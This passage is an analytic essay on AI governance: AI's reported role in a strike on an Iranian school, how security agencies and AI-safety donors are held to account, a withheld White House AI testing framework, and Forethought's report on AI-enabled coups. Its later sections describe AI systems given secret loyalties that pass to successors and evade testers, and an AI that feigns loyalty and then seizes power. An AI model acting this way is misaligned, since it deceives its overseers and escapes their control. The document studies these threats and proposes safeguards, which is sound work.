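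Most of what the public knows about AI's part in the strike on an Iranian school comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials named flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts as well as AI, so a partisan newsletter overstated AI's role when it summarised the investigation under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

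| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Pentagon investigators and the UN mission both attribute the strike to the United States |
| Old intelligence and images contributed | Officials told Bloomberg so, but the Pentagon has not published its findings |
| Maven recommended the school as a target | Bloomberg reported this; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
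| A human made the final decision | David Petraeus, a retired general, believes so, but he was not part of the operation |
| Claude played a part | Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time; Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, it had |

Old intelligence can mislead people even without AI. In 1999 American planners relying on outdated maps bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It would be a failure of the AI if Maven selected a school as a target despite having good information, but human analysts might have made the same mistake if everyone had the same bad information.

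AI may have made that mistake harder to catch by speeding up the process. Newsweek reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 50 teams had shared the checking equally, each would have had a little over an hour per target, and ten teams would have had less than 15 minutes. Even if a person approved the strike, it matters how many people were checking and whether they had time to look at a recent photograph.

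The school strike is more relevant to how a military behaves after a serious error with AI than to the kind of loss of control that matters for extinction, since the missiles went where American forces sent them. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report, says that an investigation began in March with interviews of service members, but the military delayed reviewing the intelligence. In July members of Congress demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon still had not released them.

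## How security agencies and donors can be held to account

Americans unhappy with how the Pentagon has handled the Minab investigation can vote against the president's party or ask their members of Congress to keep pressing for the findings. Someone unhappy with a grant from Coefficient Giving can do neither, because voters don't elect its donors and can't remove them. That is a good reason to give the power to compel people to a public agency rather than a charity, but it is a weaker reason when the agency works in secret, because voters can't punish mistakes they don't know about.

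| Test | US security agency | Large US private foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leaders? | An elected president, with the Senate's consent for the most senior posts | The donor, or a board that picks its own members |
| What can outsiders learn? | Broad policies and budgets, but officials classify much of the rest | Every grant, but not the reasons for it |
| Who can stop a bad decision? | The president, Congress or a court | The board, or a court if the decision is illegal |
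| What happens after a failure? | Inquiries, dismissals or new laws, if people find out | Often nothing, unless the donor loses confidence |

### Who watches the security agencies

Congress can supervise intelligence agencies better than voters can, since few people would change their vote over how the NSA tests AI models. Its armed services and intelligence committees can question officials in private, and it can refuse to fund a programme. In 2003 it stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a DARPA project that would have searched huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism, but a classified annex let some of the research continue at other agencies.

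Members of Congress often can't use the secrets they know to hold security agencies to account. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, knew otherwise but could not say so because the programme was classified. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of phone records was illegal, and Congress ended it. The courts and Congress corrected the abuse only after the leak, for which the government charged Snowden with espionage, while Clapper kept his job until 2017.

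Most departments also have an internal inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct. The Defense Secretary can block some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations on national security grounds. President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

Courts can overrule an agency, as one did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but judges tend to defer when officials say the evidence is secret. In 1948 an American bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and revealed almost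 nothing about the equipment. An agency that lost control of an AI system could also find it hard to separate information that needs to stay secret from information that is merely embarrassing.

### Who watches the donors

A private foundation must list the recipient and amount of each grant on a public tax return, though the return can appear almost a year after the money goes out. Donors can avoid this disclosure by giving through an ordinary company that files no public return, or through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that need not reveal which donor recommended which grant. This is one reason Manifund had to guess at so many figures.

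American charities may not support candidates for office, and a private foundation that pays for lobbying owes a heavy tax. Congress added the lobbying rule in 1969, partly because the Ford Foundation had given grants to eight former aides of Robert Kennedy. Foundations can still fund research that lobbyists later use, and a rich donor can spend unlimited personal money on independent political advertising.

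State attorneys general can act when someone misuses a charity's assets. Because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were able to negotiate conditions with it before it restructured in 2025. But they have no power over a grant that is merely unwise. If Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI did make AI more dangerous, the law required nobody to investigate it. By contrast, the fraud at FTX had legal consequences, and Effective Ventures, the charity behind several effective altruism projects, agreed to repay about $27 million to the bankrupt company.

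A foundation can depend heavily on a single donor. Crary says the Future of Life Institute got most of its funding from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum and gave it $650 million in 2021. A public agency would normally have to ask a legislature for that kind of money every year.

### Is it undemocratic to give so much?

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings thinks people should judge large gifts partly by how they affect the relationship between givers and everyone else. In her 2022 book, *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, she argues that philanthropy gives the wealthy outsize influence over decisions that affect the public, according to the publisher's summary. Kyoko Uchida, in a review quoted by Access Philanthropy, identifies two objections in the book. Philanthropy can be an exercise of plutocratic power, and it can be paternalistic, meaning that donors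 act on their own judgement of what is good for people instead of those people's. The law makes this easier through tax benefits, weak oversight and rules that protect a donor's intentions.

The first objection applies to AI safety better than the second. Paying to test whether a model can hack doesn't take a choice away from anyone, unlike paying for a town's school and insisting on its curriculum, which takes a choice away from parents. But if the same donor funds most of the people who advise Congress on AI, other citizens have less say over which dangers their representatives hear about.

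In *Private virtues, public vices*, a review of Saunders-Hastings's book, Boesch (2024) interprets her as asking donors to consider how their gifts affect democracy, not to stop giving. Donors can do this voluntarily, for instance by funding critics, but if their accountability is only voluntary, they can end it.

Ted Lechterman would rather change the rules. Lechterman (2022), in *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, says philosophers have concentrated on donors' decisions and neglected the institutions that make those decisions possible. His book includes a scheme of vouchers whose price rises as a person buys more, according to Saunders-Hastings, in *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman's Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices*. Suppose the first voucher costs $1, the second $2 and so on. Buying N vouchers then costs

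1 + 2 + ... + N = N(N + 1)/2 dollars.

Ten vouchers cost $55 and a thousand cost about $500,000, so someone who spends roughly 9,000 times as much gets only 100 times as many. Under this scheme a billionaire would still have more influence than a teacher, but the gap would be much smaller. AI safety would also receive much less money unless the government made up the difference, since most of the field's funding came from one couple.

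*The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (Lechterman, 2020) examines a different complaint about charity, that rich people should help through political reform instead. Donors who fund AI policy work do try to bring about political reform, and critics then accuse them of buying influence. Satisfying both groups of critics is difficult, but a donor could come close by funding several sides of a debate and publishing every grant promptly.

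*Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy*, an essay on the EA Forum, rejects the idea that gifts need special democratic approval. If someone spends $10 on a book instead of donating it, nobody thinks the public should have voted on the purchase. It adds that Americans have already approved the tax breaks for charity through their elected representatives. The tax argument is fair, though Congress could also repeal those breaks. The book comparison works less well for very large gifts, because funding congressional staff might change AI policy in a way that buying a yacht would not.

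Defenders of big donors also point out that donors give far less than governments spend. In 2024 the US federal budget was almost $7 trillion, more than 400 times the $16 billion that the 50 biggest donors gave, according to *Are Billionaire Philanthropists Effective in Their Altruism?*, another EA Forum essay. In AI safety, however, a donor can outspend a government agency, as Coefficient Giving outspends CAISI.

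### Persuading and compelling

In Compact, William Thibeau argues that donors should have to disclose their grants and that Congress should attach conditions to federal AI contracts. Companies would have to disclose the instructions and values they train into their models, let the government audit them, and certify that the models will carry out lawful orders "without an engineer's veto". He also favours models whose weights anyone can download, so that the country never depends on a few labs.

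Disclosing grants would take little effort, and much of the information is already public. The contract conditions mostly concern AI companies, which sell to the government, and would not affect a foundation that sells it nothing. The preference for downloadable models would worry people who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

Donors can reply that they only persuade, whereas a security agency can compel. Recent history supports this. Although voters could not remove the donors, they could elect Trump, who rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI that RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had helped to draft.

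This reply applies to advice and research, but not to grants that make AI more powerful. If a donor helps a company build a dangerous model sooner, everyone bears the risk, including people the donor never persuaded. Still, a foundation cannot raid a laboratory, classify its own mistakes or send someone to prison, so it makes sense to impose stricter checks on a security agency.

### The framework nobody outside can read

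Many of those checks depend on information, which is why Leicht worries that secrecy would shut outside experts out of the debate.

The Trump administration's framework for testing AI models is a current example. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) explains that the June executive order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for working with AI developers. Officials met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

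By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that challenges abuses of presidential power, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records. It accused the administration of running a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), published by Protect Democracy, complains that officials now choose which companies can release products, with no oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. That overstates what the executive order allows, since taking part is voluntary. But a company might hesitate to refuse, because the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

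The government first produced 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms for joining a related clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, the names of the "trusted partners" who get models early, and the legal authority for the whole arrangement.

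On 30 October the administration refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of what it found:

| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding them |
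|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law and internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | Presidential communications, deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law and confidential customer lists |

The list includes no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Officials say that releasing the classified material could cause "grave damage to national security" and that they cannot separate out any part that would be safe to publish.

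The government has a good reason to hide the names of the partners, because hackers could target companies with early access to a powerful model. Publishing the details of a test could also help a developer cheat on it. But the government has withheld the entire seven-page framework, and some of it is probably safe to publish, such as what companies must do and whether the tests cover anything besides hacking. Without that information, outside researchers cannot tell whether the government would notice a model that was likely to escape human control.

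A judge can read the documents privately and decide whether the secrecy is justified, but Bot Mutiny found no such ruling by early November. Congress can also demand the documents, and its committees may have been able to see them despite the refusal. FOIA has also become slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* calls the law broken and reports that the request backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year and that simple requests to the Education Department took an average of 171 days.

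The military faces a similar lawsuit. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) announced a suit on behalf of The War Horse, a nonprofit news organisation, over the Pentagon's refusal to disclose how senior officials use generative AI. Nonprofits brought both cases, so private money pays for some oversight of the state. However, FOIA does not apply to foundations, so a journalist cannot sue Coefficient Giving for its internal emails about a grant.

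### How a few people could seize a state

Secrecy would matter more if an agency controlled the most powerful AI in the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the Oxford research nonprofit Forethought, argues that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. Two of its authors did most of the research while working for Open Philanthropy.

Coups used to need many willing people. Advanced AI could change this in three ways:

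1. **Fewer people carry out orders.** Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse or tell someone. If AI systems take over their jobs, a president could press for systems that obey him personally. In a war or another emergency, the military might deploy them before anyone had settled what they should do with an illegal order.
2. **AI systems have hidden loyalties.** A company's chief executive could tell obedient AI systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including ones that the army later uses to run its weapons.
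3. **A few people have exclusive access.** Officials or executives might keep the best AI for themselves, citing security. They could use it to plan, to hack into the army's robots or to design weapons in secret, while everyone else had only weaker models to detect them with.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the first change matters. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so. The chance that they all obey is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. If automation leaves only three commanders, the chance rises to 0.8³, or about 51 percent. Real officers watch one another, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research suggesting that units are more likely to comply when they expect others to support the coup. The 1 percent is therefore too low, but persuading three commanders would still be much easier than persuading 20.

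Forethought describes an imaginary American superintelligence project in 2030 that goes wrong in all three ways. Its director replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. These systems build a secret loyalty into every later system, and outside testers fail to find it because the project is so far ahead of everyone else. The armed forces adopt the later systems, and military robots eventually surround the White House on the director's orders.

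The plotter could also be the president, in which case civilian control of the armed forces would offer little protection. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders expand their own power than because of classic coups. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes people already in power among those who might seize an automated military.

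A coup need not kill many people, but it could lead to extinction if the plotters use an AI they may not control. Forethought warns that an AI that was only pretending to be loyal could later take power from them, and by then it might command an army.

These scenarios require AI far more capable than anything available when the report came out, and the military versions mostly require armies to replace soldiers with machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one must explain why courts, rivals and other means of correction would fail. Forethought's explanation is that AI could replace the people who would resist, but this assumes that rivals cannot build good enough AI of their own in time. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) thinks defenders have structural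 advantages against hidden loyalties, though he sees more work to do.

Exclusive access is the most immediate of the three problems. When a company restricts a model that is very good at hacking, a few people decide who may use it. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, an EA Forum essay about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, warns that once publicly downloadable models have similar abilities, smaller groups could disrupt important networks at a critical moment. So both restricting a dangerous model and releasing it can help someone seize power. Forethought proposes sharing such models with several trusted groups that monitor one another.

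### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Independent auditors would have access to a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it, so that they could look for hidden loyalties. Several people would review each change to that code. Developers would also keep a digital fingerprint of every finished model in several places, so that anyone could check whether someone had altered the model.

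No single person should be able to command enough military AI for a coup, and an army should buy its systems from several providers. Using several providers works only if they are independent. If they all used one company's AI to design their robots, a secret loyalty in that AI could end up in every robot. Forethought also suggests a remote off switch that does not depend on the AI's cooperation and, more tentatively, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens.

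Thibeau also wants audits and disclosure of what companies teach their models, but he and Forethought would probably disagree about obedience. Thibeau wants AI that carries out lawful orders, while Forethought wants AI that refuses unlawful ones even when a commander insists they are legal. Forethought admits that it does not know exactly what the AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when the president and Congress might disagree about which orders are lawful.

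A single national project would make most of these safeguards harder, because no rival would be advanced enough to check its work. Forethought therefore advises against one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, though it accepts that merging the labs could slow the race between them and protect models from spies. If a government does merge them, Forethought prefers a partnership with companies to outright nationalisation, overseen by courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries. Leaving one private company far ahead of the others would be dangerous for similar reasons, and Forethought thinks company leaders are most likely to insert secret loyalties into models.

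### Combining public power with outside checks

A government could keep the power to stop an AI developer but let people outside its control check the developer's work. One model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress set up after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The board inspects financial audit firms and can fine them. Compulsory fees fund it, so it does not have to ask the firms it inspects for money. Its 2025 budget was about $400 million, roughly forty times that of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A similar board could license AI auditors, and it should probably also assign them to labs, because a lab that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

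For classified projects, some outside experts would need security clearances. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has advised the Pentagon on secret technical questions since 1960. When the Pentagon decided to end its contract with JASON in 2019, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons stepped in to keep the group going. Advisers with several clients in government are harder to silence than those who depend on the agency they are criticising.

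Like Senator Wyden, cleared experts could not tell the public what they had seen. A law could require them to publish short answers to a few fixed questions, such as whether the project has a working way to shut its AI down and whether any of the experts disagree. They could give their full reasons to members of Congress from both parties, as Forethought recommends for sensitive information about AI. They would also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews secret surveillance programmes, leaving it with too few members to do much of its work.

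Governments can also fund researchers without letting officials pick the results they like. Under Britain's Haldane principle, ministers set the overall research budget but experts choose the individual projects. A public fund for AI safety could work this way, with a budget fixed for several years and a board whose members serve staggered terms. Donors could pay into the fund if they gave up the right to choose the recipients, which would also reduce the influence of donors who own shares in AI companies. The board would publish its grants and the reasons for them, and anyone with a stake in a lab would have to stay out of decisions about testing that lab's models. Congress could still abolish the fund, but would have to do so by a public vote.
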